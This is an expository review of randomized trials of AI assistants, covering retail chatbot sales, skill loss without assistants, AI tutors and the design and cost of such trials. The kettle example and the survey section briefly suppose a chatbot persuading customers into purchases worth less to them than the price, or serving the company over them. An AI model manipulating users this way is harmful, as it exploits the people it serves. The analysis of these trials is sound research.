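Fang and colleagues report an experiment that compared a chatbot with no customer service at all. A large online retailer that sells across borders used its human agents only for customers who had already bought something. People with a question before buying got an automatic notice that customer service was unavailable. In September and October 2023, the retailer randomly assigned two-thirds of 44,614 of these pre-purchase customers to a chatbot that could answer in their own language. The rest still got the notice.

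The control group had neither an older chatbot nor a human agent, so this comparison is with no assistant at all. People in that group could reread the product page, search the web, shop elsewhere or give up, as they would have before the chatbot existed.

Customers with the chatbot spent an average of $1.95, compared with $1.68 for those without it. This was an increase of 16.3 percent (confidence interval about 5 to 28 percent). The chatbot raised the share of customers who bought something from about 6.0 to 7.3 percent and did not detectably change how much each buyer spent.

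The size of the gain depends on the alternative. The notice may have put some people off, which would exaggerate the chatbot's advantage over silence, so Fang and colleagues ran further comparisons. The chatbot alone did about as well as human agents. A chatbot that passed difficult questions to a person raised sales by 25 percent compared with the notice and by 11.5 percent compared with human agents alone, though the evidence for the second figure is weak. So the same chatbot could be worth a lot to a small shop that can't afford support staff and very little to one that already has them.

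Six other experiments at the same retailer used AI for different purposes, and the results varied in a similar way. Better translation of search queries raised sales by 2.9 percent, and AI-written product descriptions raised them by 2.1 percent. The descriptions helped only where the existing text was short or missing. Replacing human-written titles for Google advertisements with AI-written ones had no significant effect.

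Higher sales don't establish that customers were better off, because sales measure what people paid, not their consumer surplus, which is how much more a product is worth to them than its price. Suppose a woman asks the chatbot about a $27 kettle. If it tells her something useful and she buys the kettle, which is worth $30 to her, she gains $3. If it talks her into buying the kettle when it is worth only $20 to her, she loses $7. Sales rise by $27 either way. If the chatbot warns her that the plug won't fit her sockets, sales don't rise, even though that may be the answer that helps her most.

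Fang and colleagues recognized this problem and looked at what happened after the purchase. Customers who had the chatbot did not return significantly more products over the following year, and a slightly larger share of their reviews gave four or five stars, though the evidence for this is weak. If the chatbot had misled many people, they would probably have returned more products and left worse reviews.

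This is reassuring but not conclusive. As Fang and colleagues point out, customers may not bother to return a cheap product across a border. Only about 3,000 of the customers bought anything, too few to detect a modest rise in returns. The chatbot also changed who bought, so random assignment no longer makes the buyers in the two groups comparable. Returns also don't show whether someone would have found a better product at another shop.

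In several of the retailer's uses of AI, customers with few past purchases increased their spending the most. Fang and colleagues think these customers have more trouble finding and judging products, so information helps them more. Inexperienced customers may also be easier to persuade, and sales figures would look the same either way. The retailer did not release the chatbot's conversations, which might have helped show whether the chatbot was informing customers or persuading them. Two of the researchers had consulted for the company, and a third had been an employee.

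### Customers who wanted a person

The retailer's customers had no human alternative, but many companies use chatbots to serve people who would rather talk to an employee. Most of the evidence on how these customers fare comes from surveys. In a survey of 3,566 customers by the analyst firm Gartner, half said that generative AI made service easier, and 87 percent called the option of reaching a human essential (Davison, 2026, *If GenAI provides support, customers want access to a human*).

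A survey by Twilio, which sells communications software, found that 83 percent of Australians try to get past AI agents to a person. They spend an average of 101 seconds trying, while an AI interaction saves 63 seconds, Lagonsin (2026) reports in *Australians shun AI customer service for human help*. Subtracting one figure from the other doesn't show that each customer loses 38 seconds to AI, because the people who try hardest to reach a person may not be the ones who save time, and the survey had no comparison group that reached a person directly.

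People don't seem to avoid company chatbots only because they dislike AI. *Customers Are Ditching Companies That Force Them to Talk to an AI Agent* (Tangermann, 2026) reports a poll of 1,001 Americans in which more than half said they try to get around chatbots, but 85 percent said they would be likely to accept an automated system that solved their problem nine times out of ten. Parloa, which sells such systems, commissioned the poll. *Customers prefer third-party GenAI to chatbots* (Gibson, 2026) reports that the Gartner survey also found customers were about three times as likely to use outside AI tools for a service problem as the company's own chatbot. One possible reason is that people suspect the company's chatbot of serving the company's interests over theirs.

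The second Alibaba experiment comes closest to testing the effect of steering customers to AI, because customers with standard problems got AI or a person depending on which worker they were matched with. Their ratings dropped by 0.41 points, which suggests that many would have preferred a person. The experiment doesn't show how customers fare when they ask for a human and can't get one.

A failed chatbot can also worsen customers' experience of the human help that follows. In Zhang and Narayandas's study, customers transferred from an unsuccessful chatbot suspected that a very fast reply came from another bot, and a slower reply from the agent improved their mood. In a survey for *Customer Service Operations* (2026), customers strongly disliked transfers in which the next agent knew nothing about their problem, and preferred an introduction that passed on the details.

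Repeat contact is a poor measure of harm from steering because it misses customers who give up. Suppose 100 customers reach a person, who solves the problem for 62, and the other 38 come back. Another 100 get a chatbot, which solves the problem for 50, while 38 come back and 12 give up. Repeat contact is 38 percent in both groups. The 12 who gave up may not have left a rating either, so the company would have to contact them to learn that their problem was never solved.

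## What users can do once the assistant is gone

Researchers distinguish performance with the assistant from unassisted performance, which is how well people do a task when the assistant is no longer available. The distinction matters more for a student who wants to manage alone later than for a customer who needs help once with a late parcel. An assistant that gets the student's homework right may or may not prepare the student to work without it.

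Work that people produce with an assistant, such as the pasted answers in the Argentine email trial, is weak evidence of what they can do on their own. To measure that, researchers have to test them later without the assistant and give the same test to people who never had the assistant. The following scores are invented.

| | Practice problems | Exam without an assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Practiced with an assistant | 90 | 60 |
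| Practiced without one | 70 | 65 |

The assistant's effect on the students' skill is the difference between the two groups' exam scores, 60 − 65 = −5 points. The first group's 30-point drop after losing the assistant overstates the harm, because some of its 90 points came from the assistant's help. The exam was also harder than the practice problems, since the second group's score dropped too.

### When dependence is a loss

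An adult who has relied on a calculator for twenty years may be hopeless at long division and no worse off, because every phone contains a calculator. In the invented example, suppose students will have the assistant for a share q of the problems they face later. Compared with never having had it, their average score changes by

q × 20 − (1 − q) × 5

This is zero when q is 0.2, so students who will have the assistant for more than a fifth of those problems are better off. For a calculator, q is close to 1, so dependence does almost no harm. But the calculation leaves out several things that matter more for AI assistants than for calculators.

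Users need to notice mistakes. A calculator almost never gets arithmetic wrong, and someone who presses a wrong key can catch the mistake with a rough estimate. An assistant's errors are harder to spot, as in the Oxford trial, and spotting them often requires knowing what the user skipped learning.

Skills also build on each other. A child who has only divided by calculator may not know when to divide, and will have trouble with algebra. An accountant who learned arithmetic at school and then got out of practice has lost much less. Some people also want the skill itself. A woman who is learning French to talk to her grandchildren gains little from a perfect translation, whether we measure benefit by her desires or by a list of goods that includes knowledge.

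AI tools are also sometimes unavailable. Scientific American describes a study of Polish physicians who had each performed at least 2,000 colonoscopies. On some days but not others, they had an AI system that flags precancerous growths. In the three months before the system arrived, they found at least one such growth in 28.4 percent of colonoscopies. After it arrived, that rate was significantly lower on days without it. The study wasn't randomized, so a change in patients or workload could explain part of the drop. If the physicians did get worse at finding growths unaided, patients examined on days without the system were more likely to have one missed.

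### Fifteen fraction problems

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Grace Liu, Brian Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 1,222 people in total. The first gave 354 American adults 15 fraction problems, which took about 13 minutes. A randomly chosen group had GPT-5 in a sidebar. The researchers gave it each problem and its solution, so a participant could type "answer?" and get the right answer at once. After 12 problems the assistant disappeared without warning, and everyone did the last three alone. Participants could skip any problem, and their pay did not depend on their answers.

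| Last three problems | AI group, first experiment | No AI, first experiment | AI group, second experiment | No AI, second experiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solved | 57% | 74% | 71% | 77% |
| Skipped | 20% | 11% | 10% | 7% |

The first experiment probably exaggerates the damage. To remove people who couldn't do fractions, the team excluded anyone who solved fewer than 3 of the first 12 problems, but people in the AI group who couldn't do fractions could pass by copying the assistant's answers. This rule and an attention check together removed 26 percent of the comparison group but only 3 percent of the AI group, which therefore kept more of its weak participants.

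In the second experiment, with 667 people, Grace Liu and colleagues fixed this by testing everyone on three easy problems beforehand. The AI group still did worse at the end, but by 6 percentage points (0.20 SD, with an interval from 0.03 to 0.36) instead of 17. The difference in skipping was no longer significant. The third experiment used reading comprehension, and the researchers report the same overall pattern, in which the AI group did worse and gave up more once the assistant was gone.

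Ten minutes is too short a time to unlearn fractions, so the difference between the groups may have another explanation. The people without an assistant may have spent those minutes warming up, or the people who had just lost one may have resented doing by hand, for the same pay, what the assistant had been doing for them. Either effect would be harmless if it wore off by the evening but serious if it built up over years of daily use, and the experiments can't show which happens because they tested people immediately. The researchers caution against concluding that AI lowers persistence in all tasks, but they argue that, at a minimum, it takes away practice.

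### Asking for answers and asking for hints

After the second experiment, people in the AI group reported how they had used the assistant.

| Use of the assistant | Share of AI group | Solved | Skipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mainly to get answers | 61% | 65% | 13% |
| For hints or clarifications | 27% | 76% | 5% |
| Not at all | 12% | 89% | 7% |
| Comparison group | | 77% | 7% |

People who asked for answers did worst, and those who asked for hints did about as well as people without an assistant. Participants chose what to ask, so this doesn't establish that asking for hints protects people. Those who wanted answers may have cared less about the task from the start. The four groups had done about equally well on the pretest, but its three easy problems measured skill only crudely and didn't measure how hard someone would try later.

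The people who never used the assistant scored 12 points above the comparison group. The assistant can hardly have been the reason, so they must have been more able or more determined to begin with. People who asked it for answers scored 12 points below the comparison group, and an equally large difference in ability or determination could in principle explain that whole gap too.

The randomization does let us estimate the average effect of using the assistant. Correcting for take-up, as in the sleep example, changes the 6-point loss to about 7 points for the 88 percent who used it. We can only guess how that loss divides between people who asked for hints and those who asked for answers until someone randomly assigns people an assistant that gives only hints or one that gives only answers.

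### A college experiment with the opposite result

Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, report that AI helped people learn. They invited 211 undergraduates to supervised sessions at Middlebury College in Vermont. The students had up to 35 minutes to learn about blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing and write an essay of about 500 words. Some students, chosen at random, could use any AI tool and had a ChatGPT account open on their computer, while the others could use only traditional resources. Everyone then took a five-question test without any help.

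On a test taken without AI, students who had been given access to AI got 6.7 percentage points more of the answers right than students who had not, who averaged 56.3 percent. The difference is 0.27 SD, or about one extra correct answer for every three students. Only 68 percent of those given access used AI, so the effect of using it is about 0.27 ÷ 0.68 = 0.40 SD. On another test without AI a week later, the students who had been given access were still 5.1 points ahead. Graders also gave higher marks for style and relevance to a second essay these students wrote that day without help.

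AI access led to more rule-breaking on the first test, but Contractor and Reyes calculate that this explains at most a modest part of the gain. Students who had used AI estimated its effect on their scores fairly accurately, unlike the software developers who wrongly thought it had made them faster. Students without AI expected it to help more than it did.

Several differences between the two studies could have produced opposite results. The most important may be what the assistant took over. In the fractions study, participants practiced the same skill they were tested on, so each answer from the assistant removed some of that practice. At Middlebury, the test covered facts and mechanisms, while AI took over some of the drafting. Students with access to AI spent 12 percent less time writing and 10 percent more reading and searching.

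The participants also had different motives. The Middlebury students knew that they would be tested and that their performance affected their pay, while the people solving fractions got a fixed fee and had no reason to prepare for anything. The groups without AI had different resources, too. People solving fractions saw the correct solution after every mistake, which is a good way to learn and hard for an assistant to beat. The Middlebury students had only an introductory reading on an unfamiliar subject and whatever they could find on their own, so an assistant's explanations had more room to help.

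The participants and the delays before the final test also differed. Researchers could find out which differences matter by changing one at a time, for example by telling half the people solving fractions that a paid test without AI will follow.

In both studies, how students used AI was linked to how well they did later without it. Contractor and Reyes used chat records to separate students who had mainly asked ChatGPT to explain things (49 percent of AI users) from those who had it do the work (32 percent). The first group still had its gains a week later. The second group wrote better essays with AI but lost that advantage without it. Students again chose how to use the AI, so this comparison has the same weakness as the one between hints and answers.

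### Patent lawyers after three months

Both experiments tested people who had used an assistant for less than an hour. In *Does AI Assistance Enhance or Erode Expertise?*, Autor, Rodchenko and colleagues (2026) followed patent lawyers for three months. They randomly gave 90 of 133 lawyers at 11 American firms an AI writing tool from Google for their daily work, and the other 43 did not get it. After about 10 days and again after about 90, each lawyer drafted a patent for an invented product, using the tool if they had it. Then everyone had to correct a draft full of errors without using AI. Lawyers from another firm graded the work without knowing who had used the tool.

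*AI improved patent drafts, but lasting skill gains depended on experience* (Nordqvist, 2026) reports that the tool improved the drafts by 0.34 SD after 10 days and 0.38 SD after 90. Less experienced lawyers gained the most on the drafts. On the correction task without AI, lawyers with at least seven years' experience did 0.45 SD better if they had spent the three months with the tool, while the juniors were no better on average. In Lichtenberg's *The economist behind the ‘China shock’ says AI is a paradoxical ‘skill-disequalizer’* (2026), Autor called AI "a performance equalizer, but a skill-disequalizer." In his view, only people who already understood the work could learn from the tool.

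That is plausible, because a senior lawyer who reads an AI's draft every day gets practice in finding faults, which the last task required, while a junior may not yet see them. But the evidence for a difference between seniors and juniors is thin. The trial's registration, *AI & Expertise research with patent lawyers* (Autor, 2025), lists a planned sample of up to 350 participants. According to Park's Korean summary of the paper, *Google과 NBER이 공개한 특허변호사 133명과 AI의 협업 실험 결과* (2026), only 91 lawyers completed the correction task, and 24 of them were juniors, 7 without the tool and 17 with it.

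A rough margin of error for the difference between two such small groups, in standard deviations, is

1.96 × √(1/7 + 1/17) ≈ 0.9

An average gain of zero among juniors is therefore compatible with a true gain as large as the seniors', and also with a serious loss. For the 67 seniors, the same calculation gives a margin of about 0.5 SD, slightly more than their estimated gain, although statistical adjustments can make the real margin smaller. Google Research's *Does better work always mean better workers?* also reports that juniors with the tool had both more strong scores and more weak ones, but with 17 people, that could easily be chance.

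Google paid for the trial and employs six of the seven researchers, and the law firms draft patents for the company. But the result doesn't make the product look especially good, and the blind grading protects against favoritism.

Other trials with professionals found that skills gained with the tool did not last without it. *Generative AI and the Temporary Upskilling of Knowledge Workers*, by Wiles, Krayer and colleagues, reports a trial with 573 participants in which some consultants used ChatGPT for data science tasks outside their expertise. Those with ChatGPT scored higher on all three tasks, but afterwards they were no better at answering technical questions without it. The researchers compare the assistant to an exoskeleton, which makes people stronger while they wear it. Such temporary help may be enough for a consultant who needs one data analysis a year. Contractor and Reyes cite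 a more harmful case, in which software engineers learned an unfamiliar programming library with an assistant and then did substantially worse on a test without it.

### Tutors in real courses

In ordinary courses, students decide how often to open an assistant, and they also have friends, teachers and other AI tools. *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*, by Jing Liu, Tracy Sweet and colleagues, reports a trial at the University of Maryland in fall 2025. The tutor was based on GPT-4o and worked from course materials that instructors had selected. The researchers randomized the 30 instructors rather than their 2,379 students, and some of the instructors got the tutor for their course sites.

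In comparisons between sections of the same course, access to an AI assistant lowered final grades by 0.37 SD, enough to move a student from the middle of the class to about the 36th percentile. Across all courses, the estimated drop was 0.29 SD, with weaker statistical support. Grades fell more than twice as much for students whose parents had not been to college as for other students.

Students with the tutor also participated less in activities on the course site, such as quizzes, discussions and assignments, by 0.90 SD. Jing Liu and colleagues suspect that the tutor replaced some of their studying. About 74 percent of requests to the tutor were for information, explanations or solutions, 11 percent were for practice or test preparation, and fewer than 1 percent were for feedback on the student's own work.

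A course grade is a less direct measure of skill than a test without AI. If quizzes and discussions count toward the grade, students who skip them lose marks even if they have learned as much. Grades also depend on the instructor, and with only 30 instructors, a few strict graders in one group could shift the result, even when comparing sections of the same course. Students without the tutor could presumably use ChatGPT, in which case the trial measures what a tutor adds when other AI is already available. The trial's result is still bad for a product that universities would buy to raise grades.

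By contrast, Google's trial in Sierra Leone found that students' math scores improved more with AI than with normal lessons. For eight weeks, teachers used the company's Gemini tutor in half of their math lessons. The teachers set the goals, students worked in pairs with prepared prompts, and the class discussed the results. Google DeepMind's *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone* (2026) reports a gain of 0.26 SD over normal lessons, with the stronger students gaining most, and describes the overall gain as more than a year of typical progress. That comparison implies that students in these schools normally gain less than 0.26 SD in a year, so it would not apply to schools where students learn faster. The trial also can't show how much of the gain came from the AI rather than from the pair work and discussions.

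In *One Click Away*, Oreopoulos and Low (2026) tested the math site Khan Academy with an AI tutor in 18 Tennessee middle schools. Students seldom used the tutor, and the gains were small and similar to those from Khan Academy without an AI tutor. The result is better evidence of whether children will use a tutor than of what they would learn from it, and a school deciding whether to buy one needs to know both.

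### Encouraging students in Chile

Sometimes researchers can't withhold an assistant. In an encouragement design, everyone has access, and chance decides who gets a push to use it.

Gallegos (2026), in *Guidance Over Adoption*, used this design in an econometrics course at a Chilean university, where he had built a special version of ChatGPT for the course. University rules did not allow him to withhold it from any student, so before the midterm exam he sent a random third of the students three messages that introduced the assistant and showed how to use it. By the exam, about 51 percent of the students who weren't sent the messages had used the assistant, and the messages raised that share by 11 percentage points. The estimated gain in grades was only 0.05 SD.

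This is weak evidence that the assistant didn't help. The confidence interval for the effect of the messages runs from about −0.17 to 0.28 SD. Because the messages changed the behavior of only one student in nine, the effect of using the assistant would be nine times as large, about 0.5 SD, with an interval from roughly −1.6 to 2.5. The assistant could have greatly harmed or greatly helped the students who responded to the messages. A trial that shifts use by only 11 percentage points would need thousands of students to distinguish between these possibilities.

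Gallegos then ran a second experiment before the final exam. A random half of the students received emails telling them to learn with the assistant by working through problems step by step as with a tutor, having it write practice questions, and checking its answers. These students scored 0.22 SD higher, and the share who passed rose by 13 percentage points from 65 percent. Among the business students, whose exam also had multiple-choice questions, the gain was confined to questions that required written reasoning.

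Both sets of messages raised use by about 11 points, so extra use alone probably doesn't explain the better grades. But advice to practice and check one's answers is good with or without AI, and Gallegos acknowledges that the emails may have changed how students studied in general. A third group given the same advice without any mention of an assistant would have shown whether they did. The experiment also can't show how students would have fared with no AI, since 95 percent of those who got no advice were already studying with some AI tool.

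### What the larger body of research adds

*The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (November 2026), by Walker, Fesler and colleagues and published by Stanford's AI Hub for Education, covers 52 studies of generative AI in education. For the latest update, they reviewed 868 new papers and judged only 32 to have strong evidence of cause and effect. Most of these studies were done in universities, and just five tested tools for students in American schools.

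The reviewers conclude that AI is more likely to help learning when students use it to understand something than when they use it to produce work, though neither use helps consistently. Some studies of AI explanations, practice and feedback report gains over ordinary materials, and others report none. Students often enjoyed working with AI more without learning more. In one German study, future teachers preferred a chatbot to Excel for analyzing physics data but learned about the same amount with either. None of the studies can show whether gains last beyond the short term, because the follow-ups that still found gains took place only three days to a week later.

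Other summaries are worded much more confidently. *39 meta-analyses, 39 positive findings* (Barshay, 2026) reports on an audit of meta-analyses (studies that pool the results of many others) on AI in education. All 39 were favorable, and the audit found serious flaws in them. Since none of them produced a bad result, they can't be detecting ones like Maryland's.

### What separates tools that build skill from tools that replace it

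| Trial | What people did with the assistant | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Grace Liu and colleagues | Mostly asked for answers to practice problems | Worse without it |
| Contractor and Reyes | Mostly asked for explanations | Better without it, also a week later |
| Wiles and colleagues | Solved problems outside their expertise | No better without it |
| Autor and colleagues, seniors | Drafted patents, with long experience | Better without it |
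| Autor and colleagues, juniors | Drafted patents, with less experience | No clear change |
| Jing Liu and colleagues | Mostly asked for information, explanations or solutions | Lower course grades |
| Gallegos, second experiment | Received advice on using it as a tutor | Better exam grades |

The best explanation for most of these results is that people learn what they do themselves. An assistant helps people build a skill when it takes over other work and leaves them more time or better material for the part they need to learn, but it replaces the skill when it takes over that part. It can do both for the same student if she has it format her references and then write her argument. This doesn't mean that explanations always build skill, because many of the Maryland students asked for explanations, and reading a clear one can feel like studying even when it takes the place of a quiz.

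Prior knowledge seems to matter too. Experienced lawyers gained more than juniors on the task without AI, and the gains at Middlebury and in Sierra Leone tended to be larger among stronger students. While people are using an assistant, it often helps the weakest most, as it did in the trials of writing and customer service. If it teaches the strongest most, a company or school that measures only assisted work will see performance gaps narrow and miss the widening gaps in unassisted skill.

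Few trials have randomly varied the design of the assistant, and their results don't agree. In a 2025 experiment that Walker and colleagues describe, Turkish high school students who practiced math with an ordinary chatbot did worse on an exam than those whose chatbot withheld answers and gave hints based on guidance from teachers. In a newer experiment, American college students learned more from a chatbot that gave them the answer and an explanation at once than from chatbots that began with encouragement and hints. The chatbots in the newer experiment gave feedback on work the students had submitted, so the students had already done some thinking before they saw the answer. This might explain the different results, but another trial found no significant benefit from making students try a problem before they could ask the AI.

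A more promising idea is to make students show what they can do before they move on. In one study described in the Stanford review, researchers added an AI tutor to a math program for American middle school students. Students improved significantly on the practiced material only when the program required three correct answers in a row before the next topic. Even then, the tutor produced no significant overall improvement on a later test.

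## What trials cost and where they break down

Several trials of assistants had too few participants to answer their main question. For example, only 24 junior patent lawyers completed the correction task without AI, so although their average gain was zero, the true average could be a large improvement or a serious loss. More participants would have narrowed that range, but the trial would have cost more. Recruiting more people does not solve other problems, such as people who refuse to work without AI.

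### How many people a trial needs

Researchers usually aim for 80 percent power, meaning an 80 percent chance of a statistically significant result if the effect is as large as they expect. For two equal groups and an effect of d standard deviations, they need roughly

people per group = 16 ÷ d²

With n people in each group, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of about √(2/n) standard deviations (SD). For a trial to reach significance four times in five, the true effect has to be about 2.8 standard errors, which is 1.96 to pass the usual threshold plus 0.84 because the estimate can fall below the true effect by chance. If d is the true effect in SDs, solving d = 2.8 × √(2/n) for n gives 15.7 ÷ d² people per group, which most people round up to 16 ÷ d².

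A trial needs about 175 people per group to detect an effect of 0.3 SD, which is about what the Mexican mental health app achieved, and about 1,600 per group to detect an effect of 0.1 SD.

Low take-up sharply increases the number of people a trial needs. If only half of the people offered an assistant use it, the effect of access is half as large and the trial needs four times as many people. The first set of messages to students in Chile changed the behavior of 11 percent of them, and at that rate a trial needs about 83 times as many people (1 ÷ 0.11²).

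Asking the same people several times has the opposite effect. Much of the spread in loneliness scores comes from lasting differences between people, and a survey before the trial lets researchers subtract most of that. Further surveys during the trial average out good and bad days. If any two answers from the same person correlate at r, and researchers use one survey before and m surveys after the start, they need only this fraction of the original number:

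(1 + (m − 1)r) ÷ m − r²

The table applies this with r = 0.7.

| Effect | One survey, at the end | One before, one after | One before, four after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 SD | 175 per group | 90 | 50 |
| 0.1 SD | 1,600 | 820 | 460 |
| 0.04 SD | 10,000 | 5,100 | 2,850 |

Zhao and colleagues surveyed people once before their deactivation experiment and four times during it. Their published result for loneliness implies a standard error of about 0.045 SD, compared with 0.08 for a trial of the same size with a single survey. The extra surveys and statistical adjustments improved precision about as much as tripling the number of participants would have.

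Even so, only estimates above about 0.09 SD could reach significance in their trial. If the true effect on loneliness were 0.05 SD, any significant estimate would overstate it by more than three quarters. This is why small trials that report a significant effect tend to exaggerate it. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends a p-value threshold of 0.005 instead of 0.05 for new claims. That would make false positives rarer but require about 70 percent more people.

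### What it costs

The deactivation experiment was cheap. Each of the 625 participants could earn $22.25 for completing the surveys. The 306 people who gave up AI for two weeks could earn another $80 each, and the 319 who gave it up for a day could earn another $5.71 each.

625 × $22.25 + 306 × $80 + 319 × $5.71 ≈ $40,200

That is an upper limit, since some people dropped out or broke the rules. It leaves out salaries, the browser extension and the work of screening 7,900 ChatGPT users to find the participants.

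Trials cost much more when they have to detect smaller effects. In the large social media experiment, leaving Instagram improved people's mood by 0.04 SD. Zhao and colleagues would have needed about 6,200 people and $400,000 to detect an effect that small with the same methods, assuming they could measure mood as precisely as loneliness.

Skilled workers cost more. METR's early-2025 trial paid 16 developers $150 an hour for work on 246 tasks that took about two hours each, or roughly $74,000 in pay. A laboratory trial of whether AI helps novices do biology ran for eight weeks with 153 people and cost $1.9 million, or more than $12,000 per participant. In *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT* (METR, 2026), Luca Righetti argues that money was a smaller obstacle than staff time and expertise. The trial took a team of four more than a year, and few people know how to organize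 one.

A company that runs an assistant doesn't have to recruit or pay participants. It can withhold a feature, such as memory of past conversations, from a few randomly chosen users, called a holdout. Suppose it has 100 million users and withholds the feature from 100,000 of them for six months. If the feature earns 20 cents per user per month, the company gives up $120,000. By comparing the holdout with all its other users, it could detect an effect as small as 2.8 ÷ √100,000, or about 0.009 SD, on anything it records.

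### Developers who didn't want to work without AI

In August 2025, METR began a second trial to see whether newer AI tools still slowed experienced developers. In *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) explain why they no longer trust its results.

The design was the same as in the first trial, with each task randomly assigned to allow or prohibit AI use. Ten developers from that trial and 47 new ones from a wider range of projects worked on more than 800 tasks in total.

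| | Change in time per task with AI | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| First trial, 16 developers | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Second trial, 10 returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Second trial, 47 new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

AI seems to have sped people up in the second trial, although both intervals include no change. But more developers than before declined to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Among those who took part, 30 to 50 percent said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One said they avoided tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without.

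Random assignment can't correct for tasks that developers never submit to the trial. Suppose every task takes 100 minutes without AI. With AI, 60 percent of tasks take 95 minutes and the rest take 40 minutes, an average saving of 27 percent. If developers submit only the tasks that take 95 minutes with AI, even a perfectly run trial will measure a saving of 5 percent, which is correct for those tasks but far too low for the developers' work as a whole.

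METR had also cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour. This probably made developers less willing to work without AI, so better tools don't explain the whole increase in refusals.

Other problems arose after random assignment. Some developers were less likely to finish a task when they couldn't use AI for it, and one finished none of those tasks. Some produced work of different quality with and without AI. Measuring time had also become harder, because developers would start an AI agent on one task and do something else while it ran. If an agent works for an hour and its user spends ten minutes instructing and checking it, either figure could count as the time the task took.

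METR concludes that AI probably sped developers up more in early 2026 than a year before, and that its estimates of the speed-up are probably too low. A blogger writing as TFD (2026) tried to estimate how far off they are in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*. The published data show a speed-up of about 6 percent overall, 12 percent on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten by at least an hour, and 25 percent for the developer who gained most. TFD assumes that half of all tasks and developers are missing from the data and resemble the ones that gained most, which gives an overall speed-up of about 20 percent. TFD chose assumptions that favor AI, but the tasks that developers refused to do without AI may have gained more than any in the data.

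### Ways around refusal

Higher pay and shorter trials would persuade some of these people, and METR is considering both. More people would agree to a week without AI than to three months, but a week is too short to show how they would adapt. METR also expects trials to become more expensive as AI improves, because researchers have to pay people to do the work without it. At $50 an hour, the task that takes 2 hours with AI and 20 without costs $100 in the AI group and $1,000 in the other.

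Researchers could assign each developer to use AI for all their tasks or none, which would remove any reason to hold back particular tasks. But developers keen on AI would be even less willing to join, and the trial would need many more participants because it could no longer compare each developer's work with and without AI. Giving everyone the same task also prevents developers from choosing their tasks, but that task may not resemble their usual work.

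METR's later trial, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), gave participants eight hours to make a program run faster with either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. The Fable 5 group needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as the Opus 4.6 group got in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Because everyone had a capable assistant, nobody had a reason to refuse, but the trial also couldn't measure how much either model helps compared with no assistant.

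Surveys avoid the problem because they don't require anyone to give up AI. Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers how AI had changed their work. The median worker reported working three times as fast but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on how METR phrased the question. Speed can increase more than value because people use AI for tasks that otherwise wouldn't be worth doing, such as making an elaborate chart of their data. METR's own employees reported smaller gains in value than any other group. METR suspects this is because they know how badly the developers in its first trial misjudged their own speed.

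In the same survey, the median worker said they would give up 29 percent of their salary to keep AI for a month. METR considers this weak evidence and suggests repeating the question with a real chance of losing access. People would then have a reason to answer carefully, and the few who lost access could show what a month without AI does. That group would not include the workers who named the highest prices.

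Sometimes an outside event takes AI away from everyone, including people who would have refused to give it up for a trial. *AIDev* (2026) cites a study estimating that a temporary regional restriction on language models reduced developers' productivity by 6.4 percent. On June 12, 2026, a US export control order cut off access to Fable 5 for 19 days. Hua (2026), in *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done*, compared 297 developers who had been using it with 8,908 who used Opus 4.8 throughout. With Fable 5 available, the share of code changes that made it into a project within a week was 1.4 percentage points higher, with an interval from −1.4 to +4.3.

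Most of these developers had switched to Opus 4.8 during the suspension, so the comparison is again between two assistants. The measure was also insensitive, because more than 90 percent of their changes went in within a week anyway, and in a sample that Hua checked, developers had approved 95 percent of the changes themselves. Researchers who rely on such events can't choose the date, the people or the product.

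### Dropouts and lapses

People also drop out after a trial begins, which biases the comparison little if similar people leave each group. In the deactivation experiment, 85.9 percent of those assigned to two weeks without AI completed the survey at the end of that period, compared with 74.3 percent of those assigned to one day. The two-week group had $80 at stake, which may be why more of them stayed.

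If everyone who stayed in the one-day group would also have stayed in the two-week group, then about 36 of the 263 people who finished the two weeks (11.6 of the 85.9 percentage points) would have quit in the one-day group. Comparing similar people in both groups would mean removing those 36, but nobody knows who they are.

Removing them would lower the group's average loneliness by about 0.25 SD if they were the 36 loneliest, or raise it by the same amount if they were the 36 least lonely, assuming scores follow a bell curve. With an estimated effect of −0.10 SD, the true effect could therefore be anywhere from −0.35 to +0.15 SD, even before allowing for chance.

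These bounds are valid without any guess about who left, but their extremes are very unlikely. To cancel the result, the 36 would have to be about 0.73 SD less lonely than the others who finished (0.10 × 263 ÷ 36), beyond any difference at the start. That is a large gap for people who differ mainly in needing $80 to stay. Half that gap is easier to believe and would cut the effect to 0.05 SD. This calculation is simpler than Zhao and colleagues' calculation, which also used earlier surveys from people who later left.

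The best way to deal with dropout is to keep people in the trial, for example by paying both groups well for the last survey and following up with those who don't answer. Records that don't depend on a survey, such as exam results or hospital visits, help even more.

Some participants finish a trial but break its rules. Of those who finished the experiment, 81 percent of the two-week group and 92 percent of the one-day group had fully complied. Dividing the 0.10 SD estimate by 0.81 would raise it to about 0.12, but this probably overcorrects, since a person who sent ChatGPT one message on the twelfth day counts as a violator after eleven days without AI. Undetected lapses would make the correction too small. The software would not have detected someone using a different assistant on a phone, and participants stood to lose $80 if they admitted it.

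### Comparison groups that use AI anyway

Researchers call it contamination when people in the comparison group also use AI. It can happen without anyone breaking a rule, because search engines now answer questions with AI and phones come with assistants installed. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a guide to reporting tests of AI in chemistry and biology, adds that participants may use AI at home after a session or hear about its answers from someone in the other group.

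Contamination hides both good and bad effects. Suppose using an assistant improves an outcome by 0.2 SD. If everybody in one group uses it and nobody in the other does, the trial needs about 400 people per group. If 90 percent of one group and 40 percent of the other use it, the groups differ by only 0.1 SD, and the trial needs about 1,600 per group. A team that planned for 400 will probably find no significant effect and may conclude that the assistant doesn't work.

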